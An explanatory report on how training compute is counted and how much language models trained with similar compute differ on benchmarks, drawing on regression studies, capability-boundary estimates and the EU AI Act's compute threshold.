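# How much language models trained with similar compute differ in capability

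## How training compute is counted and capability gaps are converted into it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it is one of the few quantities a developer knows before training starts, and companies and regulators use it as an early, rough gauge of what the finished model will be able to do. Two models trained with the same compute can score far apart on the same test. How wrong can a regulator or developer be about what a model can do if they know only its training compute?

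The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, and may then argue that the presumption is mistaken. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers typically know this one to three weeks before the final training run begins. At that point there is no model to test, so any judgement about capability has to rely on the compute figure. If models trained with equal compute can differ in capability by as much as a tenfold change in compute would make them differ, a model at 10^24 operations may already do what the regulator expected at 10^25, and its provider will have had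 no duty to notify the Commission. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but only after someone notices what it can do. Developers who space their own safety tests by compute face the same problem.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model a very large body of general text, now often trillions of tokens, and adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model. Post-training adjusts this model further, using example answers to instructions (instruction tuning) or rewards for good answers (reinforcement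 learning). Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

People expect compute to predict capability because of regularities called scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. Loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in well-allocated compute cut it by about 11%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But one team trained all these models on one body of text. The law describes what happens when a developer scales up a fixed training recipe, and doesn't show how much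 results can differ between recipes.

The same work is the source of the standard way of counting. When a model reads one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass through N parameters costs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens of training text

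C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For example, Meta trained Llama 2 70B, an open model released in 2023 with 70 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of the European threshold.

The parameter count, N, depends on which parameters are included. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The later Chinchilla study counted them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. The choice matters little for large models. Including the token table adds about 5% to the count for the 48-layer network above, but it would multiply the count by about 17 for one of Kaplan's small networks, which has two layers of width 128. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters,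 the convention is to count only the parameters that are active for a given token.

The alternative is to calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak the run achieved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of models, gives an example in *Estimation*. OpenAI reported that a version of ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4x, which is small compared with the differences between models discussed later.

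Training compute is harder to estimate when a developer doesn't publish the model's parameter count, token count or training hardware. Epoch AI grades its entries by 90% confidence intervals of ±3x, ±10x and ±31x, and gives GPT-4 as an example of the widest. That interval runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times the estimate, so its upper end is about 1,000 times its lower end. For some entries, compute is estimated from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns against using those entries to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

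### What the estimate leaves out

The formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pre-training tokens, counts only pre-training compute. For some models, leaving out later training barely changes the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering, they cite a post-training share of about 20%, which they say they would not have expected a year earlier.

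A 20% correction is only about a tenth of an order of magnitude. A bigger problem is that a FLOP of post-training can improve a model far more than a FLOP of pre-training. Erben and colleagues examine one post-training step of Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. The step, which teaches the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original training. It raised the average score over a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Adding so little compute makes practically no difference to whether a model crosses a threshold on total compute. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

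Counting only the compute used for parameter updates can leave out most of the total. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so a count of the updates alone would miss more than 99% of the compute. Reinforcement learning on language models also requires compute for generation, because the model has to produce answers before they can be rewarded.

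Sources differ on whether training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Erben and colleagues would exclude it where other training runs could reuse the data, though they concede that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The trade outlet PPC Land reports in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* that the Commission's 2025 guidelines include it. Compute counts usually exclude failed and experimental runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the common measure as the operations needed to train the final version of the system, and Erben and colleagues recommend the same measure. The compute a model uses to answer a question, called inference compute, is not part of training compute, although a reasoning model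 that uses more of it often scores higher.

Two models described as having "the same compute" usually had about the same pre-training compute, within the error of the estimate. Anything the developers did outside that count will show up as a difference in efficiency.

### From a score gap to a compute factor

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. For instance, MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest problems in a collection from mathematics competitions. Scores range from 0 to 100%, so they cannot rise linearly forever. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, they tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

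Converting scores to log-odds straightens the S-shaped curve. If p is the fraction of questions a model gets right, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.41 and 55% becomes +0.20. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this form, with a separate slope and intercept for each model family, meaning a set of models that one developer trained at several sizes with much the same recipe. Within each family, a summary score built from several benchmarks was close to linear in log compute (R² above 0.9), but the families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

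Once the relation is a straight line, the conversion takes three steps. Write the log-odds of a model as

Y = a + b × log10(C),

so that b is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. Now take two models with equal C, the better of which lies d above the other. If the developer of the weaker model multiplied its compute by M and changed nothing else, its log-odds would rise by b × log10(M). Setting that rise equal to d gives

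M = 10^(d/b).

M is the compute-equivalent factor. It is hypothetical, because usually nobody trains the larger version of the weaker model to check it.

If two hypothetical models score 40% and 55%, the gap between them is 0.20 + 0.41 = 0.61 in log-odds. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives several values of the slope b for MMLU-Pro, from a regression on 809 released models. Over the whole sample b is 0.79, so the gap corresponds to about 5.9 times as much compute. Among the larger models of the major developers b is 0.47, and the same gap corresponds to about 20 times as much. Among those developers' smaller models b is 1.10, and the factor is 3.6.

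| Rise in log-odds per tenfold compute (b) | 50% against 55% | 40% against 55% | 80% against 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.5x | 3.6x | 26x |
| 0.79 | 1.8x | 5.9x | 94x |
| 0.47 | 2.7x | 20x | about 2,200x |

When the slope is shallow, extra compute improves scores only slightly, so a small score gap converts to a large compute gap, and the factor grows exponentially as b falls. This matters for warning because the slope is shallow for the larger models, the ones regulators worry about most. That slope is also uncertain, because it comes from 61 models and some of the compute figures for the big proprietary ones are outside estimates. Random error in the compute figures flattens a fitted line, so part of the drop from 0.79 to 0.47 could come from bad data. Even the whole-sample slope has a standard error of 0.19, and moving it by that much in either direction changes the 5.9x to between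 about 4x and 10x.

Converting gaps into compute is also less reliable near the top of a benchmark, as the last column of the table shows. Fifteen points there convert into a far larger compute factor than fifteen points in the middle, and a few ambiguous or wrongly marked questions can produce much of the gap. Epoch AI says of its own capability index that, close to 0% or 100%, a wide range of abilities all correspond to much the same score.

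Scores also need to be corrected for guessing before the conversion. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average. Rescaling the scores so that guessing earns zero turns the invented pair's 40% and 55% into 20% and 40%. Their gap widens to 0.98 log-odds, and at b = 0.79 the compute factor rises from 5.9x to about 17x. The slopes from Mertens and colleagues apply to scores corrected this way, so using them with a raw score gap underestimates the compute factor.

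A single M also assumes that both models sit on lines with the same slope, but slopes may differ between the model families that Ruan and colleagues study. Suppose the weaker model comes from a family with slope 0.47 and the stronger from one with slope 1.10. The weaker model would need 20 times its compute to catch up, while the stronger would drop to the weaker's level if its compute were cut by a factor of only 3.6. A study that reports one factor has in effect chosen an average slope for both models.

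### Which spread a number describes

Published estimates of how much models trained with equal compute differ range from a few-fold to several hundred-fold. Much of the disagreement arises because each author held different things fixed.

Release date is the most obvious variable to hold constant. Methods improve and the improvements circulate, so a sample that covers several years mixes old methods with new ones. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress alone was worth a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of their three periods, which were roughly two years apart. A developer comparing its next model with its competitors' current ones needs the spread within a period. A regulator whose threshold stays fixed for years needs the spread across dates, because the same threshold will apply to later models.

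Capability at a given level of training compute can differ between developers on average, and also among models from the same developer. A regulator who knows only a model's developer and compute can correct only for the average differences between developers. If one company reliably gets five times as much out of its compute, the regulator can learn that and adjust, but it can't predict how each new model will differ from the company's average.

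An ordinary regression estimates the average score of models at a given compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a capability boundary, the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given pre-training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on MATH Level 5. This boundary matters more than the average to someone who wants warning of a dangerous capability, because the danger comes from the best model at a given compute. Zhang and colleagues give every post-trained model the compute of its base model, so the boundary reflects the best of many attempts on the same bases. They note that it could be too low if a better post-training recipe is rare in their data.

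The number of benchmarks also affects the measured gap. If a developer concentrates on mathematics, its models will look extremely efficient on a mathematics test and ordinary elsewhere. Averaging over many tests removes some of this distortion. Ruan and colleagues found that one underlying dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among 77 base models on a range of standard benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 that feed its index, and Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may rate low on the index while being very capable in its own field. A broad index therefore suits questions about general ability, but it will understate the spread when the concern is one particular capability.

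Authors also summarise a spread in different ways, and a ratio between percentiles is hard to compare with a standard deviation. A normal distribution allows a translation. Its 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, 2.56 apart. If the logarithms of the compute factors are roughly normal and R is the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th, the standard deviation in orders of magnitude is

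σ = log10(R) / 2.56.

Mertens and colleagues report R = 41 for models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period. The logarithm of 41 is 1.61, so σ is 0.63 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.3. Under the same assumption, smaller figures can describe the same spread. Two models picked at random would differ by more than about 4x half the time, and a model at the 98th percentile would do as well as a typical model with about 20 times its compute.

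All of these numbers depend on the slope, b. The 41x figure uses b = 0.79, and the same scatter in log-odds would convert to about 530x at b = 0.47. This shows how much dividing by a smaller slope can inflate the factor, but it isn't an estimate for large models, whose scatter may well be smaller. The assumption of a normal distribution is also weakest in the tails. Mertens and colleagues have 122 models from major developers, so only two or three are above the 98th percentile.

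## Statistical studies of released models

Developers have released thousands of language models, and many of them have a benchmark score and enough public information to work out their training compute. A researcher can fit a line relating score to compute and measure how far each model falls from it. This costs almost nothing compared with training models for the purpose, and it covers far more training recipes than one laboratory could try. But developers choose all the parts of a recipe together. A company that can afford more compute often also has better data and more experienced engineers, so part of the rise in scores along the line comes from those advantages rather than from compute. Developers also mostly don't publish failed runs, so the data leave out some of the worst results.

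### What 809 models show at equal compute

Mertens and colleagues took most of their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face scored open models under the same test conditions until March 2025. They added proprietary models from other sources and collected training-token counts by hand from model pages and papers. For 16 models they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. The 809 models they studied came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and none are reasoning models.

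Their regression adds terms for release period and developer to the straight line between MMLU-Pro log-odds and log compute:

Y = a + b × log10(C) + period + developer + e.

The period term takes one of three values, depending on the release date. The developer term has a separate value for each of ten major developers and one each for large, medium and small other developers, with the value for small developers set to zero. The model effect, e, is the model's score minus the sum of these terms.

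At the whole-sample slope of 0.79, ten times the compute would take a model from 40% to about 59%. The regression has an R² of 0.53, so compute, release period and developer together leave 47% of the variation in log-odds unexplained. Mertens and colleagues divide the explained part using a Shapley decomposition, which averages each variable's contribution over every order in which the variables could be added to the regression. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer for 14–18%, and the release period for only a few per cent. If the sample includes only the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the unexplained share falls to 36%.

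The 7.5x estimate of shared progress comes from the period terms. The terms for the middle and last periods are nearly equal (0.70 and 0.69), so the regression places all of that progress between the first and middle periods, and 7.5x does not describe a steady rate.

On MMLU-Pro, the model effect differed 41x between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten major developers' models. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, this gap rose to 186x. Assuming a normal distribution again, the standard deviation was 0.63 orders of magnitude on MMLU-Pro and 0.89 on MATH Level 5. Shared progress was also larger in mathematics, at 11x. The researchers suggest that some developers targeted mathematics.

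A large part of the model effect probably comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model. In the leaderboard data, 770 entries come from only 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues give each fine-tuned version the token count of its base, so versions of the same base have practically the same compute, and any difference in their scores has to come from something else. The 41x figure covers only the major developers' own models, but fine-tuning contributes there too, because these companies often release a base model together with an instruction-tuned version. The regression can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from differences in pre-training data or from luck.

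### How much the developer explains

All ten major developers get more from their compute than small developers, with an estimated advantage ranging from 2.3x for DeepSeek to about 61x for Microsoft and Nvidia. The table below converts Mertens and colleagues' published coefficients into compute factors, first against small developers and then against Meta. The last column uses their separate regression on the 61 major-developer models with above-median compute.

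| Developer | Against small developers, all 809 models | Against Meta, all 809 models | Against Meta, 61 larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62x | 13x | 0.00005x |
| Microsoft | 61x | 13x | 9.5x |
| 01.AI | 23x | 4.8x | 4.2x |
| xAI | 13x | 2.8x | 52x |
| OpenAI | 10x | 2.2x | 31x |
| Anthropic | 8.7x | 1.8x | 18x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| Google | 6.2x | 1.3x | 7.9x |
| Meta | 4.8x | 1x | 1x |
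| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.5x | 7.4x |

Some of these differences come from how the compute is counted. Ruan and colleagues also found Microsoft's Phi models to be unusually efficient, probably, they think, because Microsoft spent compute on generating training text and the usual count omits it. DeepSeek-V3's compute may instead be overcounted. The figure used, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a count of all its 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. Counting only those gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, some 18 times less.

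Other estimates in the first column are very uncertain. OpenAI's coefficient is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so a 95% interval for its advantage runs from about 0.2x to 550x. OpenAI's models use far more compute than those of small developers, so any error in the slope affects the estimate of OpenAI's efficiency.

The ranking is fragile, as the last column shows. xAI is 2.8 times as efficient as Meta in the full sample, but 52 times as efficient among the larger models. For the larger models, the gap between the two companies' coefficients is 2.830 − 2.028 = 0.80 log-odds. Dividing by the slope for those models gives 0.80 / 0.467 = 1.72 orders of magnitude, or 52x. With the full-sample slope of 0.79, the same gap would convert to only 10x. Changing the 0.467 slope by one standard error in either direction, with the gap held fixed, gives a factor of 24x or 190x.

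The gap also depends on the slope. When the slope is shallow, the regression attributes less of the lead of the companies with the largest models to compute and more to developer effects. This would explain why xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all rise so much in the last column. If errors in the compute figures have flattened the slope, they have also widened the gap that is then divided by it. Nvidia is the baseline for that regression, and taken literally the coefficients make xAI over a million times as efficient as Nvidia, which ranks first in the full sample. Neither result is credible. With 61 models shared among ten developers, a company's effect can depend on one or two odd entries.

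The full-sample effects are a better basis for a rough comparison. Their standard deviation across the ten developers is about 0.46 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.63 for models within a developer. If the two are independent, they combine to 0.78, which means a ratio of about 100x between the 90th and 10th percentiles for someone who knows only a model's compute and release period. Knowing which major developer trained the model narrows the ratio to 41x, but most of the uncertainty remains.

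### Why compute still explains progress at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier (the highest-scoring models of each period). This finding is compatible with the 41x gap because compute varies far more than efficiency does.

In the first period, the best model was Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% with 10^23.9 FLOP of training compute. In the last period, it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% with an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so the 3.7 orders of magnitude between the two models add 2.9, more than the entire rise. Shared progress adds 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta adds 0.3. The model effect subtracts 1.3, because Llama 2 70B is well above the line for Meta's models and GPT-4.5 is below the line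 for OpenAI's.

The share of variation in log-odds that compute explains therefore depends on how widely compute varies in the sample. If efficiency has the standard deviation of 0.78 orders of magnitude calculated above, compute would explain about 65% of the variation among models spread evenly over 3.7 orders of magnitude of compute, and about 12% among models spread evenly over a single order of magnitude. It would explain none of the variation among models trained with identical compute.

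The 80–90% figure is also less solid than the comparison between the two models. It is compute's share of a single model's total score, so it depends on the level of compute at which one starts counting. The published shares, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, fit a starting point near 10^18 FLOP. Starting at 10^22 FLOP would give roughly 52% and 81%. The comparison between the two models needs no starting point, but it relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. If that estimate were ten times too high, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, if the slope stayed the same. Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates and still found that compute was the main source of frontier growth.

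A government can use this relation to estimate roughly how capable the best models will be after another thousandfold increase in compute. It is much less useful for comparing this year's models on either side of a threshold, since their compute may differ by only a factor of two or three.

Below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. In early 2023 it was Google's Flan UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached 15% with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftyfold reduction. Progress shared across developers and effects specific to individual developers contributed about equally. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. The models that fall below a regulator's fixed compute threshold become more capable each year and differ more from one another.

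### The boundary that few models exceed

Zhang and colleagues estimate a capability boundary, the level that only the top 2% of models exceed, whereas a regression line describes typical models. They use about 5,000 existing evaluations and their own tests of about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026.

Zhang and colleagues find the 98% boundary with quantile regression. Ordinary regression penalises an error equally in both directions, but they penalise a score one point above the curve 49 times as much as a score one point below it (0.98 / 0.02 = 49). The curve with the lowest total penalty leaves about 2% of the models above it. They also require the curve to be S-shaped in log compute and never to fall as compute grows.

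Zhang and colleagues did not fit a curve through the highest score at each level of compute. That score depends on how many people tried and can be set by a single outlier. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, which its maker called "Benchmaxx", scores 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model built on the same base scores 8%. A gain that nobody else can reproduce is more likely to come from preparation for the test than from a better method, though Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

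| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% | rose somewhat at first |
| BBH | varied difficult reasoning tasks | 70% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 56% | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 54% | rose |
| MUSR | multi-step reasoning | 54% | stable |
| GPQA | advanced science questions | 42% | stable |

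To test whether the curve holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the curve on one period and checked it on the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models under the earlier period's curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

This result is weaker than it sounds. With an error of two points either way, anywhere from 0 to 4% of new models could have exceeded the boundary, when 2% should have. Coverage also doesn't measure how far models exceed the boundary. A flat line that ignores compute did only moderately worse. Its coverage was off by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

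Mathematics was an exception to this pattern, as more new models exceeded the old boundary on MATH Level 5 than expected, especially in the earliest comparison. Models released after the leaderboard closed moved the boundary again, mainly at the high-compute end. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed instead of compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

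Some of that comes from developers training small models on much more text, rather than from greater efficiency. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^24 on 15 trillion. But more text can't explain the difference between the two benchmarks, since the same base models were tested on both. The 54% in the table also appears to be out of date. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens takes 10^24 FLOP, and the newer estimate for the best such models is 94%. A regulator who used the older boundary to decide which models could be strong at mathematics would have been badly wrong within about a year.

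Post-training is probably one reason why mathematics behaves differently. Base models score close to the boundary for post-trained models with the same pre-training compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Their scores also rise less consistently with compute, and a base model often scores below another trained with less. A developer who tests a base model's mathematical ability may therefore learn little about what it will be able to do after post-training.

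The upper edge of scores can be predictable even though individual models scatter widely below it, partly because a high percentile of a large sample varies less than a single score. In a sample of 1,000 independent models with normally distributed scores, the standard error of the 98th percentile is about a tenth of the standard deviation of the individual scores. Fine-tuned versions of the same base model are not independent, so the real error is larger, but the edge is still much steadier than any one model's score. The edge is probably also steady because hundreds of people fine-tune the same popular base models, and on tests of knowledge they run into the limit of what the base model learned. They can fall short of that limit in many ways, for instance by using poor data or by training for an unrelated purpose.

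A stable boundary gives a plausible upper figure for the next model's score but doesn't predict the score itself, because ordinary models score far below the boundary. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, a small developer's model trained with 10^24 FLOP in the last period would typically score 19% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guessing, and a Qwen model 31%. The boundary is about 51% after the same correction, down from 56%. At the full-sample slope, the small developer would need about 90 times as much compute to reach the boundary, and Qwen about 12 times as much.

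The boundary can be used to anticipate a capability only as long as nobody finds a much better training recipe for it. Developers sometimes do find one, as they did for mathematics, where the size of the jump could not have been predicted from the earlier data.

### Measuring a model in another family's compute

Both of these studies require knowing a model's training compute. Ruan and colleagues had earlier found a way to measure capability in FLOP when a model's training compute is secret. They estimate how much compute a well-documented family of models would have needed to reach the same capability.

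They begin by compressing a model's scores on standard benchmarks into three summary numbers, using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. These three capture about 97% of the variation. A regression then weights them to give a single capability value P for whatever task is of interest. Within one family f, P rises in a straight line with log compute:

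P = w × log10(C) + b.

Here w and b are the slope and intercept for that family. Turning the equation round gives the family-equivalent compute of any model m:

log10(C_equivalent) = (P_m − b) / w.

Ruan and colleagues use Llama 2 as the reference family. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP matches what the line predicts for Llama 2 at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, it is five times as compute-efficient as Llama 2. The method also gives an equivalent compute for GPT-4, but not its efficiency, because OpenAI has never published the actual training compute.

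The reference line is based on the three sizes of Llama 2, whose training compute spans only a factor of ten, from 8.4 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Estimating the equivalent compute of a model much better than Llama 2 70B requires extending the line beyond that range, and the further it is extended, the more an error in w affects the estimate.

Even so, the method gives independent evidence that families differ in efficiency. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then used them to predict the performance of 30 larger models. On tasks such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, predictions from the benchmark summary were much more accurate than predictions from training compute, as one would expect if the same compute produces different amounts of capability in different families. Their published curves also remained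 accurate for models released later, including Llama 3.1 405B.

The method assumes that all models in a family are equally efficient, which Ruan and colleagues list as a limitation. The 41x gap between models from the same developer suggests that this limitation could be serious, although those models may belong to different families.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that using principal component analysis to summarize benchmark scores treats errors in the benchmarks as real differences in ability, and that the main component mostly tracks model size. If so, a comparison based on that component would understate how much models of similar size differ in skill. Kearns fitted an alternative statistical model that allows size to affect ability, ability to affect scores, and each score to contain error. It predicted results on unseen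 tests more accurately.

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they applied their boundary method to such components. Only the first component's boundary rose clearly with compute, while those for the second and third were almost flat. A compute-equivalent factor becomes enormous or meaningless when the boundary is flat, because two models can differ on that component in ways that no amount of extra compute would close.

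### Adding reasoning models

All of these methods are harder to apply to reasoning models, because developers raise these models' scores by training them to reason and by letting them generate more text for each answer. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute used while answering. When they put the ten back, the variance shares didn't change and frontier progress depended somewhat less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The unchanged variance shares are weak evidence, because adding ten models to a sample of more than 800 can hardly change them.

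In Epoch AI's study of newer models, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) reports that above 10^24 FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA's science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. After correcting for guessing among four options, the rise is about 16 points, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.64 in log-odds in the middle of the scale. This is between the 0.47 and 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. On MATH Level 5 the rise is 17 points, with much more scatter. The data include the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 but not o1, for which Epoch AI had no compute estimate.

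Zhang and colleagues fitted their boundary to public data on frontier models and also found that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, but they found no rise on MATH Level 5. The MATH result is compatible with Denain's upward trend, because average scores can rise with compute even when the best small models already score as high as the best large ones. The flat boundary is the more worrying result for anyone concerned about the most capable model below a compute threshold.

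*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on one capability scale using 38 benchmarks. The method assumes nothing about compute, so it can compare reasoning models with others when their compute is unknown. Each benchmark has a curve between 0 and 1 with its own difficulty and steepness, which allows models to be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.28. The gap of 0.51 is nearly a year of progress at the frontier, which Ho and colleagues estimate at 0.55 a year.

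OpenAI achieved this without much more training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which names GPT-4o as o1's likely predecessor. GPT-4.5, the non-reasoning model with the largest compute estimate in the comparison of frontier models above, scores only 2.09. In a regression on pre-training compute, o1 would therefore appear as a model of about GPT-4o's size that outperforms a far larger one for no apparent reason.

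The gap between the two groups has since widened. On Epoch AI's capability index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The 809-model regression covers non-reasoning models, so its 41x probably understates the spread among current models with the same pre-training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, so counting only pre-training compute missed little. Reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, have since made pre-training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

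## Direct comparisons of models from different developers and dates

Comparing two named models doesn't require assuming a slope for the line between score and compute, as every regression does. If one model scores higher than another that was trained with ten times the compute, it is at least ten times as efficient. The slope is needed only to estimate how much more than ten. The comparison also shows that a gap of that size has occurred between two finished models.

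Direct comparisons can mislead because people usually pick pairs with surprising results. The regression by Mertens and colleagues implies a spread of about 0.78 orders of magnitude among major developers' models with the same compute and release period. At that spread, roughly one random pair in nine would differ by 60x or more, so anyone who looks through a few dozen models will find such pairs. Models from different developers also differ in data, architecture, length of training and post-training, so comparing two of them doesn't show what caused the gap.

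### Gopher against Pythia and Cerebras-GPT

HellaSwag is a benchmark in which a model picks the right ending for a short passage from four options. Based on published scores, DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 need roughly a tenth as much compute to reach the same score as two families from 2023, EleutherAI's Pythia and the chip company Cerebras's Cerebras-GPT. The Gopher scores below come from *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), and the others come from *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023). The compute for Gopher is calculated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the 300 billion training tokens that DeepMind used for every size.

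| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher 417M | 7.5 × 10^20 | 44.1% |
| Gopher 1.4B | 2.5 × 10^21 | 56.7% |
| Gopher 7.1B | 1.3 × 10^22 | 69.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 6.1 × 10^21 | 45.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.4 × 10^22 | 48.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 6.3 × 10^21 | 44.7% |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 2.3 × 10^22 | 51.3% |

The gap is eightfold at a score of about 45% and about fifteenfold at 51%. Release date can't explain it, because the more efficient family is the older one. The amount of training text per parameter can't explain it either, at least for Pythia. Gopher 7.1B and Pythia 6.9B are almost the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens, but their scores differ by 21 points.

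The remaining explanations are data and training method, and people who have looked at this case disagree about which matters more. DeepMind's training text included about 2.1 terabytes of books, some 20 times as much as the Pile, the public dataset used to train the other two families. It also had far more news. Alternatively, DeepMind may have tuned its training better in ways it never described. Results on HellaSwag give some support to the data explanation. Li and colleagues found that the largest Gopher model picked the right ending 57% of the time without seeing the start of the passage, when chance is 25%. A model that has read more text of the right kind may recognise a plausible ending by its style.

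But part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. A model's answer is the ending it assigns the highest probability, and longer endings get lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. Li and colleagues corrected for length by averaging over tokens, but the scores in Dey and colleagues' main table are uncorrected. When Dey and colleagues applied a correction, their 1.3B model's score rose from 32.6% to 38.4%. If Cerebras-GPT 6.7B gained the same six points, its gap to Gopher would shrink from about 8x to 4.5x, and larger models probably gain more.

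With the correction, the ranking even reverses at small sizes. At about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, Cerebras-GPT 1.3B scores 38.4% and Gopher 117M scores 33.5%. That comparison is also unfair to Gopher because DeepMind trained its smallest models on far more text than is efficient for their size.

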